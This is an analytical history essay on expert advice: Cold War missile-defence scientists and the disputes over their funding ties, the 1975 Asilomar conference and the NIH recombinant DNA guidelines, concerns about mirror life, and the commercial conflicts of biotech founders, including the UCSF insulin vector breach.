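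Wilson found correspondence about the article in Bethe's papers. According to Matias (2026), who retells the story in *Strange Stability*, a review of the book, the physicists submitted a draft that supported the system, and the magazine's editors coaxed them into opposing it. Wilson repeated the charge in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in January 2026, adding documents from the president's science advisers. He read a 1960 letter from Bethe as a recommendation to spend $335 million on missile defence, and he quoted a 1965 panel report that favoured designing and evaluating a system. He suggested that the two physicists had calculated they could publicly oppose the Pentagon and remain insiders.

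The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists then published four replies, by the physicist Frank von Hippel, the security scholar Herbert Lin, Garwin's son Tom and the historian Barton Bernstein. *Responsibility in scholarship* (Bernstein, 2026) goes through the documents one by one. In 1960 the science committee wrote that there "may be" valid arguments about the Nike Zeus system, and Wilson dropped the "may". Bernstein thinks Bethe's letter is ambiguous and could even have endorsed a cut of $63 million. The panel warned near the beginning of its 1965 report that deploying a defence might leave the United States worse off in the long run, which Wilson did not mention. Its recommendation to keep designing one may have been a compromise among its eleven members.

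Bernstein's best evidence that Garwin did not conceal his work on the system is a letter Garwin sent to every senator in July 1969 to oppose Safeguard, Sentinel's successor. The letter said that he had contributed to the concepts used in the system. Bernstein also doubts that Garwin had any outside defence contracts after about 1952, whereas Matias concluded from the book that both men were making money from weapons makers when the article appeared.

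Nobody can settle the question of the drafts yet, because the government has closed Bethe's papers to researchers for national security reasons. Bernstein has asked Wilson to put his copies online. But a draft that supported some kind of defence would not by itself show bad faith. The theory of stability allows the defence of missile silos, and a 1980 biography of Bethe pointed out that the published article left room for a system that protected a missile site.

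Wilson's earlier work was milder. According to a grant description of his 2014 dissertation, published by Grantome, the experts "mixed multiple roles and commitments" and did not have to choose between serving the state and dissenting from it. Garwin's letter fits that description better than it fits the idea of a calculated performance.

### Whether paid ties discredit the advice

An adviser's income does not make a calculation wrong, and anyone can check the arithmetic of warheads and silos. Income matters more where the public had to take the experts' word because much of the evidence was secret and the judgement was partly political, for example on whether inspectors could detect a hidden weapons programme. Even there, an adviser's interest can explain the advice only if the advice favours that interest. Contractors stood to earn billions from building a missile defence, but many of the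 physicists opposed building one. Their support for continued research did match their employers' interests. The evidence therefore supports Wilson's claim about research better than the stronger version in Publishers Weekly's admiring review, *Strange Stability* (2025), which says that the scientists had a financial incentive to escalate the arms race.

Insiders also had direct access to decision-makers, which outsiders lacked. *Advice and Dissent*, a 1974 book by Joel Primack and von Hippel, describes the science committee's access to the White House when Eisenhower was deciding against Nike Zeus. Yet von Hippel, one of Garwin's main defenders, gives the public much of the credit for the ABM Treaty. His obituary of Garwin in Peace Magazine, *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025*, says that public opposition to nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs forced Nixon to negotiate. This agrees with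 Knopf's finding that protest can set the agenda. Insider status also did not protect the scientists from the consequences of dissent. Garwin's criticism brought him into conflict with the administration, and Nixon abolished the science committee in 1973.

### Disarmament

Wilson thinks the experts displaced the alternative of disarmament, which for him includes giving up the means of developing and making weapons. He says they put a huge amount of energy into calling it utopian. They argued that nobody could verify it, and that the first country to rearm would have a great advantage, since nobody could erase the knowledge of how to build a bomb. Wilson observes that this argument was very convenient for the military research organisations they represented.

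It may still have been correct. Hiding ten warheads gains a country little if its rival has 1,000, but gives it a monopoly if its rival has none. The American and Soviet governments also tried to negotiate disarmament. In September 1961 they published joint principles for general and complete disarmament, and in 1962 each presented a draft treaty, but they could not agree on inspection. The Americans wanted to check the weapons each side kept as well as those it destroyed, which the Soviet government regarded as spying. The delegates at Geneva had met the same difficulty in 1958. Soviet secrecy did not depend on what American experts said about disarmament, so different advice in Washington would probably not have produced a treaty in those years.

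The possibilities had widened by October 1986, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met at Reykjavik and seriously discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. The talks failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine work on space-based missile defence to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused. The obstacle was a limit on research, as one might expect from Wilson's account, but Bethe and Garwin were both prominent critics of the programme Reagan was protecting.

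In the same year, the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, showed that some inspection was possible by placing seismometers near the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (2026), three physicists' first-hand account of disarmament work in the 1980s and 1990s, includes a photograph of the group's Thomas Cochran in Kazakhstan with the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov. The experts of 1960 had good reason to expect the Soviet Union to refuse such visits, but less reason to assume it always would.

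### Multiple warheads

The agreements of 1972 left both countries free to put more warheads on each missile, and they did. Estimates vary with how one counts the bombs on aircraft, but the United States had between 4,000 and 5,000 strategic warheads in 1970 and about 10,000 in 1980. The Soviet Union went from about 2,000 to between 6,000 and 7,500. The number of American missiles barely changed in that time.

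The experts' framing did cover the problem of multiple warheads, since they are destabilizing under the theory of stability, at least on land-based missiles. Many of the experts wanted a ban on testing them, and in April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 to ask Nixon to propose a mutual halt to the deployment of strategic weapons. Henry Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with multiple warheads when he was preparing the negotiations.

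Satellites and radar can observe a missile test in which one rocket releases several warheads, but they cannot see how many warheads are under the nose cone of a missile in its silo. A ban on testing would therefore have been fairly easy to verify. Once the tests had succeeded, a ban on deployment required inspectors to look inside the missiles. The United States began its tests in 1968, more than a year before the formal talks. Wilson's criticism seems strongest here, because an approach that left research and development free until diplomats were ready to discuss deployment gave up the best chance to stop this weapon.

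Other causes contributed. The Americans did not want to give up their lead, and von Hippel, in his obituary of Garwin, also blames worst-case fears about Soviet missile defences. The ABM Treaty removed most of the grounds for those fears, but the warheads stayed. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe's Interview (1982)*, Bethe discussed the debate over multiple warheads and also named the Cuban missile crisis as one of the missed opportunities to slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

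The two governments eventually wrote this part of the theory into a treaty. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. It never took effect, and Russia abandoned it in June 2002, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

### The hawks' objection

Advocates of a stronger defence complained that arms control restrained the wrong side. Some distrusted the scientists for a reason similar to Wilson's. In 1962, *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, argued that scientific opinion, though honestly held, often rested on political judgement. It gave the dispute between Bethe and Edward Teller over a test ban as the classic example.

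The strategist Colin Gray, who advised the Reagan administration, made the fullest case. Gray thought that Soviet leaders had never accepted the American idea of stability and were preparing to fight and survive a nuclear war. In his view, leaving American cities exposed, as the theory required, therefore gave the advantage to an opponent who did not follow it. In *House of Cards* (1992) he added that arms control fails when countries most need it, because the hostility that makes them want limits also prevents them from agreeing on any that matter. In 1979 Harold Brown, by then defence secretary, told Congress that the Soviet Union built weapons when the Americans built and also when they cut, which became one of this side's favourite lines.

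*Next Steps in Homeland Missile Defense* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2025) continues the argument, describing the ABM Treaty as an attempt to codify a relationship between mutual hostages. Schelling had used the same comparison to support the treaty.

The Soviet build-up of the 1970s partly supports the hawks. It is less clear that the treaty kept the United States from building a working defence. In the two decades after leaving it in 2002, the United States deployed only a few dozen interceptors against long-range missiles, intended for small attacks by countries such as North Korea. If the treaty had been the main obstacle, one would expect a much larger system.

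Gavin raises a more awkward problem, which concerns the allies that this two-country theory largely left out. The United States had promised to defend its allies in Europe and Asia, if necessary by using nuclear weapons first. If neither superpower can gain by going first, that promise is hard to believe, and an ally that doubts it may want a bomb of its own. Horns of a Dilemma (2026), a podcast on which Gavin discussed his essay, describes this as a tension between mutual vulnerability and American commitments to allies and to non-proliferation. James Cameron, a historian of missile defence, likewise finds that American officials had to balance an interest they shared with Moscow against their commitments to allies.

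### Comparisons with AI experts

Wilson told the Harvard Gazette he had a hunch that Silicon Valley now supplies some of the most influential R&D elites. Nathan Matias, a researcher who campaigns for independent evaluation of technology, extends the comparison in his review, listing features of the Cold War debate that he recognises in arguments about AI. These include experts who say that more research on dangerous systems is the only protection against them, and scientists who keep their consulting work secret. He suggests that "safety" and "alignment" may be as elastic as "stability" was, and wonders whether well-funded scientists who warn of catastrophe want the job security that weapons research once offered. He applies the same suspicion to himself, admitting that his call for independent evaluators is also an argument for paying them.

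The comparison is useful as a list of things to investigate: who pays an expert, whether the expert discloses it, and whether the advice always leaves room for more research. It does not show that AI experts have behaved as Wilson says the nuclear advisers did. Matias offers no contracts or letters like those Wilson collected, and Wilson thinks it could take a future historian to find out what is happening now. An AI researcher who calls for a halt to research would not fit the pattern, whoever paid the salary.

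Matias also borrows a point from a review by Commander Michael Axel, who argues that physicists gained unusual influence because countries rarely use nuclear weapons, so officials have to depend on forecasts. This applies to warnings about future AI systems, but less well to the systems people already use, because researchers can test those and measure the harm they do, whereas nobody could run a nuclear war to test the theory of stability.

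## The Asilomar conference and the rules for recombinant DNA

The molecular biologists who worried about recombinant DNA in the 1970s were better able than the nuclear strategists to test their fears, because they could eventually find out whether engineered bacteria survive and spread. But many of the informative experiments were ones they thought might be dangerous. They stopped some of the work in July 1974 and met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide how to restart it. By June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American research in the field, had turned their conclusions into rules.

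### From one experiment to a moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He wanted to know whether the virus could carry a foreign gene into animal cells. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, also wondered whether the viral DNA would multiply inside bacteria. The obvious species to try was *Escherichia coli*, which biologists knew well and which also lives in the human gut.

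That June, Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts the call and what followed. It is an insider's history, as Donald Fredrickson issued the 1976 rules as director of the NIH. Pollack pointed out that SV40 could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and that Berg meant to put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that grows in people's intestines. The evidence about the virus was reassuring but thin. Some early polio vaccine had contained it, and nobody had found more cancer among the millions of people who received that vaccine. Berg consulted colleagues and put off the *E. coli* step that autumn.

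One laboratory's restraint mattered less once the work became easy for others to do. In 1972 Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA at a particular sequence and leaves ends that stick to any other piece cut in the same way. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used it to join two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Each plasmid carried resistance to a different antibiotic. They then put the combined plasmid into *E. coli*. Boyer described the result in June 1973 at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, where somebody exclaimed that researchers could now combine any DNA.

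Two researchers asked for a discussion of the hazards. On the last morning, the remaining participants discussed them for about half an hour and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee. The conference's chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, drafted the letter. In what seems to be an early version, Singer and Soll (1973) wrote that certain hybrid molecules "are potentially hazardous". In the letter they sent, quoted in Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*, they wrote that such molecules "may prove hazardous". The softer wording was more accurate, since nobody had evidence of harm. It also gave the scientists the argument they used from then on, that they should be careful because they did not know the risk.

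The academy asked Berg to lead the committee, which met for a single day in April 1974. In July, eleven scientists signed a public letter asking colleagues everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The signers also asked the director of the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. The matter was somewhat urgent because, according to Time's *Doomsday*, some of the scientists then requesting plasmids wanted to do the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

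### Four days in February 1975

About 150 scientists came to Asilomar, about 60 of them from outside the United States. Berg chose whom to invite. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the conference ended. David Baltimore, a virologist and one of the organisers, told the participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

The participants disagreed a good deal. A panel on plasmids proposed a long and cautious classification of experiments, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg worried that it would become law. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without such categories, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months. A panel on animal viruses thought that existing precautions for cancer viruses would be enough for most experiments. One member, Andrew Lewis, dissented and wanted to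 wait for safer carriers of the DNA. A day later the panel issued an amended report that moved somewhat towards his position.

The most useful new proposal was biological containment, which Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, promoted energetically. If researchers used bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory, an escape would do little harm, and fewer experiments would need expensive facilities. Roy Curtiss, a geneticist from Alabama, volunteered to engineer a weak strain of *E. coli*, as Time's *Making a Safer Microbe* reported.

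On the last evening a panel of lawyers spoke. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained what might happen to scientists and their universities if somebody got hurt, and suggested in passing that the secretary of labor might get final authority over the rules. This alarmed the audience. The organisers wrote a provisional statement overnight, and Berg hoped to settle it the next morning without many formal votes, but Brenner forced one. Only four or five people opposed the statement in the final show of hands, including Watson, Lederberg and Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. The day after the vote, the new NIH advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding.

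Under Haas's definition, the people at the conference probably did not all belong to one epistemic community. They shared standards of evidence and wanted the research to continue, but they did not share a causal belief about how dangerous it was. The organisers and their close colleagues fit the definition better.

### Matching containment to risk

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published that June, asked researchers to match containment to the estimated risk as closely as possible. It acknowledged that the estimates would be intuitive at first, so it recommended starting with strict precautions and loosening them as knowledge improved. It described four levels of containment and listed a few experiments that nobody should do yet, such as cloning the genes for toxins.

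The NIH guidelines of June 1976 turned this into a detailed scheme with two scales (Singer, 1977, *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*). The physical scale started at P1, which required standard good practice in a microbiology laboratory. P2 and P3 added special equipment, such as safety cabinets, and rooms with lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so that air leaked in rather than out. P4 required an isolated facility of the kind used for the most dangerous germs, and few existed.

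The biological scale applied to K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not usually settle in a healthy gut. EK1 meant K-12 with plasmids or viruses that rarely spread to other bacteria. EK2 meant versions that geneticists had weakened further and tested in the laboratory. EK3 meant EK2 systems that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates. Curtiss's strain, chi-1776, was the host in the first approved EK2 systems that used plasmids. It needs a supply of diaminopimelic acid, according to the culture collection DSMZ's catalogue entry, *DSM 3804*. Bacteria use this acid to build their cell walls.

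Every experiment needed a level on both the physical and biological containment scales, so that one barrier could still work if the other failed. Suppose one culture in a thousand gets past the physical barriers, and one escaped culture in a million survives outside. If the two failures are independent, one culture in a billion both escapes and survives.

The source of the foreign DNA largely determined the levels. For unsorted fragments of an organism's DNA, or for DNA from a virus, the requirements for work in K-12 included these:

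| Source of the foreign DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |
| Harmless plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Animal viruses | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |

The committee was strict about primate DNA because it might contain hidden viruses or genes that would work in humans. It was more relaxed about known material. A researcher who purified one fragment of bird DNA to 99% and showed that it contained no harmful genes could go down one step on either scale.

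Berg's 1971 plan shows how the scheme worked. The rules banned experiments with viruses that the National Cancer Institute considered a moderate cancer risk, but the institute classed SV40 as low risk, so the experiment was not forbidden. For animal viruses, the rules required either a P4 laboratory with an EK2 system or a P3 laboratory with an EK3 system. As of January 1977 the NIH had not approved any EK3 system, so Berg would have needed one of the few P4 laboratories and an approved EK2 system such as chi-1776 with its plasmid. If he then isolated a clone, a population of bacteria that all carry the same DNA fragment, and showed that it was free of harmful viral genes, he could have moved the work to a P3 laboratory. His original aim, using SV40 to carry genes into animal cells, came under separate rules. These required a defective form of the virus, and a P4 laboratory if the cells produced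 virus particles.

### What gave the rules force

The moratorium carried no penalties, yet *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that everyone observed it. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for a research institute concerned with AI risk, gives much of the credit to informal pressure among colleagues. The field was small enough for that to work. Curtiss, for example, sent hundreds of copies of a sixteen-page memorandum around the world, pledging to stop experiments he had already begun. This pressure also helped because scientists tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Pollack told Grace that he would probably have explained away his concerns if his own work had been at stake.

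The NIH made its 1976 guidelines a condition of its grants. Applicants had to estimate the hazard, describe the containment and certify that the facilities existed, and each institution had to have a biohazard committee. At first the rules bound only research that the NIH supported. According to a brief by the Congressional Research Service (1982), an interagency committee then persuaded the other federal agencies to require the same of their own grantees. Companies remained free to ignore the rules, but Grace found that they followed them more carefully than most universities did, since they had more money to spend on safety and strong incentives to comply.

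Many participants accepted limits in 1975 partly because they expected Congress or a regulator to impose worse ones if they did nothing. This motive works only while a law seems likely, so it is a weaker basis for voluntary limits than it looks.

### Cambridge, Congress and the loosening of the rules

On the evening in June 1976 when the NIH announced its guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the months of argument that followed. The city set up a review board, made up mostly of non-scientists, which met twice a week through the autumn while a complete ban remained possible. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that allowed the research but went beyond the federal rules by requiring a biohazards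 committee and regular laboratory inspections. Ann Arbor, Princeton, Berkeley and several other towns developed their own rules.

Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, and the article cites this as evidence that public participation built trust. The city also had Harvard and MIT, so it might have done as well without a review board. But the ordinance evidently did not drive the industry away, as some scientists had reason to fear it would. In *Letter from Maxine Singer to Milton P. Gordon*, Singer warned that it would cause complications if every locality wrote its own regulations, and she wanted the NIH guidelines to apply to all recombinant DNA research.

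Congress debated several bills, including one that Senator Edward Kennedy introduced in 1977, and passed none of them. On television that March, Berg said that speaking out had been right at the time but that he did not know what he would do if he had to decide again, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. He later told Grace that Congress lost interest once it saw the prospect of commercial products.

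New evidence was also making the rules look excessive. Participants at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, dismissed the fear that K-12 could turn into a dangerous gut pathogen. That February, The Harvard Crimson's *Darwin Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain* had argued that people who feared new organisms were forgetting natural selection. Most organisms with foreign genes would lose out to wild relatives that had long been adapting to their surroundings. Curtiss, who had wanted some restrictions tightened in 1974, now thought K-12 harmless and called for looser rules, according to the National Library of Medicine. His change of position fits Haas's expectation that members of an epistemic community would rethink their advice when the facts changed.

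Others thought the rules too weak. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology who had been at Asilomar, wanted broader restrictions. Singer and Berg criticised him for doing what they considered recombinant DNA experiments in his own laboratory. The NIH first relaxed the rules substantially at the end of 1978. Most experiments with E. coli K-12 no longer need review, according to a University of Utah fact sheet.

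### Whether the conference made a difference

The experts clearly influenced the text. The NIH scheme kept Asilomar's four levels of physical containment and much of its list of deferred experiments, including the ten-litre limit on cultures whose recombinant DNA makes something harmful. Eight of the fourteen members of the NIH committee in July 1976 had been at Asilomar. Löblová's Czech experts failed because officials did not want their advice, whereas the molecular biologists had asked their main funder to set up a committee and then served on it.

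The conference may have been less important than the letter of July 1974. In Britain, the Advisory Board for the Research Councils responded to that letter by setting up a working party, which reported in January 1975, a month before the Asilomar meeting. British guidelines followed in 1976 and resembled the American ones, except that they did not prohibit any experiment outright. Both countries would therefore probably have had some rules without the conference. Its main contributions were biological containment and enough agreement among scientists for the NIH to act at once.

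It is harder to say whether the rules protected anybody. According to Berg and Singer, scientists had done millions of experiments by 1995 without any documented hazard to public health. Grace concludes that the dangers were close to non-existent, but treats whether the scientists were right to act as a separate question. Even a small chance of catastrophe can justify precautions. Scientists still dispute whether their predecessors should have known in 1975 that the dangers were so small, and Grace found no strong evidence either way.

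Grace also asked what would have happened if the danger had been real. Better laboratory practice would have helped somewhat, and so would the weakened bacteria, although these turned out to be hardier than people thought. How much such precautions help depends on the organism. Suppose something escapes about once a month and the precautions halve the rate. If it causes stomach aches, they halve the problem, but if it could destroy civilisation, they only delay its escape by about a month. Grace doubts that the participants would have halted a large part of their research over a moderate, unproven risk, given how much they wanted to continue it and avoid outside regulation.

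The clearest benefit was probably that many researchers who had come from chemistry or physics, with little training in handling microbes, learned from the new rules how to do it safely. Few people had aimed at this. Berg thought the openness of the process also won scientists a good deal of public trust. A possible drawback, which Baltimore mentioned to Grace, is that concern about engineered weapons drew attention away from natural germs, which he considered more effective weapons.

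### What the organisers excluded

The organisers limited the agenda to the hazards of laboratory experiments and excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. Berg and Singer write that this was deliberate, because time was short and most of the applications that worried people were speculative and a long way off. Berg and Baltimore both told Grace that the conference succeeded largely because it stuck to scientific questions.

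They have a good case, because the participants barely agreed on how to classify experiments they understood and were unlikely to agree on eugenics before the conference ended. A 25th-anniversary workshop in 2000 provides some evidence. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) describes how the workshop brought in philosophers, historians and lawyers and took up the social questions. Those present concluded that the original model no longer suited the field, partly because views had become too polarised for consensus and partly because so many scientists now had commercial interests. Later organisers still borrowed the model, including those of a 2010 meeting at Asilomar on climate engineering.

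The critics object mainly to who chose the narrow agenda. On the third day, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of activist scientists. The group did not believe that molecular biologists could regulate the work wisely on their own, and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Participants did not formally discuss the letter. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, complained that participants assessed only the experiments they wanted to do, and so ignored commercial uses and deliberate misuse. The historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), extended the criticism to the later loosening of the rules, which she attributed to the interests of scientists and industry as well as to new evidence.

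Ben Hurlbut, another historian, thinks the model gets democracy wrong, because the people who stand to profit from a technology should not be the only ones who shape it. Blue and Hogan add that the model leaves the public and regulators to react to choices experts have already made. Cambridge is a partial counterexample, since a city board did rewrite the rules there, but it had to wait until the scientists had settled the national ones. Still, a wider meeting in 1975 might not have chosen better, because it might have kept strict rules for longer against a danger that did not exist.

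Military uses and human genetic engineering, which the conference had excluded from discussion, both came up again. One of the conference's own working groups warned against military uses and recommended a treaty to ban them. Governments had already signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it with a programme that came to include genetically modified germs. In 2015, Berg helped to organise a meeting on editing human embryos. Three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited human embryos anyway.

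### Modified crops

Containment cannot address the risks of an engineered crop, because farmers have to grow it outdoors. The *Summary Statement* warned of serious problems that might arise later from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture, but did not suggest how to deal with them. The NIH guidelines prohibited any deliberate release of an organism containing recombinant DNA. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant who voted against the final statement, regretted that no ecologists with a global point of view had attended.

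The 1975 framing passed on to later regulators the important assumption that the technique itself defined what needed special rules. The NIH's definition of a recombinant DNA molecule had not changed by 1990. In 1986 the American government set up a committee of five agencies to coordinate regulation of the technology. At about the time Fredrickson was writing, European officials were preparing two laws on genetically modified organisms, one for contained use and the other for deliberate release. Berg and Singer complained in 1995 that a plant with one precisely known genetic change faced stricter requirements than a conventionally bred plant with many unknown ones. They blamed widespread scientific illiteracy and the public discussion that scientists had started twenty years earlier, which had focused on the novelty of the technique.

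They are probably right about the category of organisms defined by technique, but it is hard to blame Asilomar for how strict the rules became. The NIH relaxed its own requirements within a few years while keeping the same definition, so the definition did not require strict rules. In the 1990s, consumers who objected to modified food often had commercial and ethical concerns that safety assurances did not address. The conference had left those questions to others, and it is uncertain whether anyone could usefully have discussed them in 1975, when no modified crop existed.

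### The 2025 anniversary and mirror life

In 2025 scientists marked the fiftieth anniversary with a conference called The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology, where participants signed a statement on mirror life. Many biological molecules have left-handed and right-handed forms, as gloves do, and living things mostly use one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but chemists can already make some mirror molecules, which are useful in research.

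The warning had come in December 2024, in an article in *Science*. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* reports that dozens of experts, including two Nobel laureates, spent months on the question and also wrote a 299-page technical report. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The scientists could not rule out that one would spread through many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of a workshop on the subject, takes the *Science* article as its starting point.

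These scientists started much earlier in the technology's development than Berg's committee did. In 1974 other laboratories were already planning the experiments the committee wanted to stop. The Asilomar scientists also wanted to make new organisms behind good barriers, whereas the signers in 2025 declared that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* adds that UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. But some of the research that might show mirror life to be safe could also make a mirror organism easier to build. Berg's generation faced much the same problem with recombinant DNA.

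Funding is again the main means of control. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy say they will not fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms, whereas Britain's public research funder has only added the subject to its guidance on research that could be misused. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), which consulted people from universities, international organisations, think tanks and industry, recommended first negotiating an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments. It thought that regulating the key enabling technologies would need more discussion.

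In February 2026 the World Health Organization published its own explanation of how mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm. ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026) summarises it as advice to keep studying mirror molecules but set clear limits on work with organisms that can reproduce. None of these statements and funding policies is a law. Participants in meetings since the warning have largely agreed that a living mirror microbe would be dangerous, but they are still debating which preliminary steps scientists should be free to take.

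## Recombinant DNA scientists who founded companies

Most of the molecular biologists who called for caution in 1974 had no commercial stake in recombinant DNA, because the industry did not exist yet, whereas the nuclear advisers in Wilson's account already had ties to weapons contractors when they gave their advice. By the end of 1980, at least three of the eleven signers of the moratorium letter (Herbert Boyer, Stanley Cohen and Paul Berg) had helped found a company in the field or were advising one. The NIH loosened its safety rules over the same years, and historians disagree about how much commercial interests influenced that decision.

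### Patents, companies and shares

The first commercial step, a patent application, came during the moratorium. In 1974 Niels Reimers, who handled inventions at Stanford, learned of Boyer and Cohen's work from a *New York Times* story. Inventors had a year from publication to apply for a patent, and MIT Technology Review recounts that Reimers had a week left when everyone had agreed on a plan. Stanford filed in November, four months after both inventors had signed the letter.

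Cohen and Joshua Lederberg, who had both opposed the final statement at Asilomar, became advisers to Cetus, a California company that had started in 1971 with more conventional microbiology. Boyer founded Genentech with Robert Swanson, a young investor, two months before the NIH issued its guidelines.

| Year | Companies and patents | Safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Stanford applies for the Cohen-Boyer patent (November) | Moratorium letter (July) |
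| 1975 | Cohen and Lederberg advise Cetus | Asilomar conference (February) |
| 1976 | Boyer and Swanson found Genentech (April); a venture capital firm invests $100,000 | NIH guidelines (June) |
| 1978 | Walter Gilbert of Harvard and others found Biogen; Genentech signs an insulin contract with Eli Lilly | First substantial loosening (December) |
| 1980 | Berg and two Stanford colleagues help to found DNAX; Genentech sells shares for $35 million (October); the patent office grants the Cohen-Boyer patent (December) | NIH lowers containment levels twice (January and November) |
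| 1981 | Cetus sells shares for more than $100 million | NIH exempts most work with *E. coli* K-12 (July) |

Nobody got rich from recombinant DNA until 1980. That June, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that inventors could patent living things made by genetic engineering. In October, Genentech offered a million shares at $35 each, and the price passed $80 within an hour, although the company had no drug on the market. Boyer's holding was worth more than $60 million by the end of the day. The Cohen-Boyer patents eventually brought in over $250 million in royalties, although Stanford charged modest rates, according to History of Information's *The First of the Three Cohen-Boyer Recombinant DNA Cloning Patents is Granted*.

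The patents also gave companies that wanted to use the basic technique a contractual reason to follow safety rules that did not otherwise bind them. In 1978 the NIH agreed that universities could license recombinant DNA inventions, on condition that licensees followed the containment standards in its guidelines.

### The insulin race

Insulin was the obvious first product. Diabetics injected animal insulin, which often caused allergic reactions, and whoever got bacteria to make human insulin would have a large market. The main competitors were Gilbert's group at Harvard, a group under William Rutter and Howard Goodman at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and Genentech, which worked with chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles. All of them were in a hurry, but a paper in the National Academies' *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) objects to the word "race"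 because the groups had different goals and strategies.

The UCSF group began with the rat gene. To copy a gene in bacteria, a biologist first inserts it into a vector, usually a plasmid, that carries it into the cell. Boyer's laboratory, also at UCSF, had built a vector called pBR322 that was easier to use than the older ones and less likely to pass from one bacterium to another. The guidelines required two steps for any new vector. The NIH committee had to approve it, and then the NIH director had to certify it. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, reconstructs what happened in 1977:

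- In mid-January the committee provisionally approved pBR322. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months, heard this by telephone and started work.
- On 4 February, at a laboratory meeting, Ullrich and others learned that the director had not certified the vector.
- On 2 March Ullrich confirmed that he had the insulin gene, the first gene anyone had cloned from a mammal.
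- On 19 March, after Rutter had telephoned the deputy director of the NIH, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria.
- On 18 April the NIH certified an older vector, pMB9. Rutter sent *Science* an article on 9 May that described the work as done with pMB9, and the group held a press conference on 23 May.
- On 7 July the NIH certified pBR322.
- On 30 September the reporter Nicholas Wade revealed the breach in *Science*.

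The group submitted its article three weeks after pMB9 was certified. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists soon asked how the group had worked so fast when a Harvard group was taking much longer over similar experiments. The university and the NIH both investigated and took no further action.

In the 1990s, the University of California sued Lilly over the resulting patent. Gilbert, the group's old rival, testified that the DNA fragments in the article matched the ones in Ullrich's notes on pBR322. In 1995 a district court agreed that the published data came from the uncertified vector, and found that the researchers had knowingly continued to use it, or its products, after 4 February. It also found that Goodman had been talking to both Lilly and Genentech from 9 March. Goodman's notes of a call to Genentech on 15 March read: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't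 apply for patent yet." Rutter had told a Senate subcommittee in November 1977 that commercial interests had not driven the experiments. The court found that his testimony was not candid and that commercial interests had driven the continued use of the results. It ruled the patent unenforceable.

The Federal Circuit overturned that last ruling in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997), holding that a patent examiner would not have cared which plasmid the researchers used or whether they had followed the NIH's rules. The judges accepted that the group appeared to have used pBR322, and they did not need to decide why. The university still lost most of the case on other grounds.

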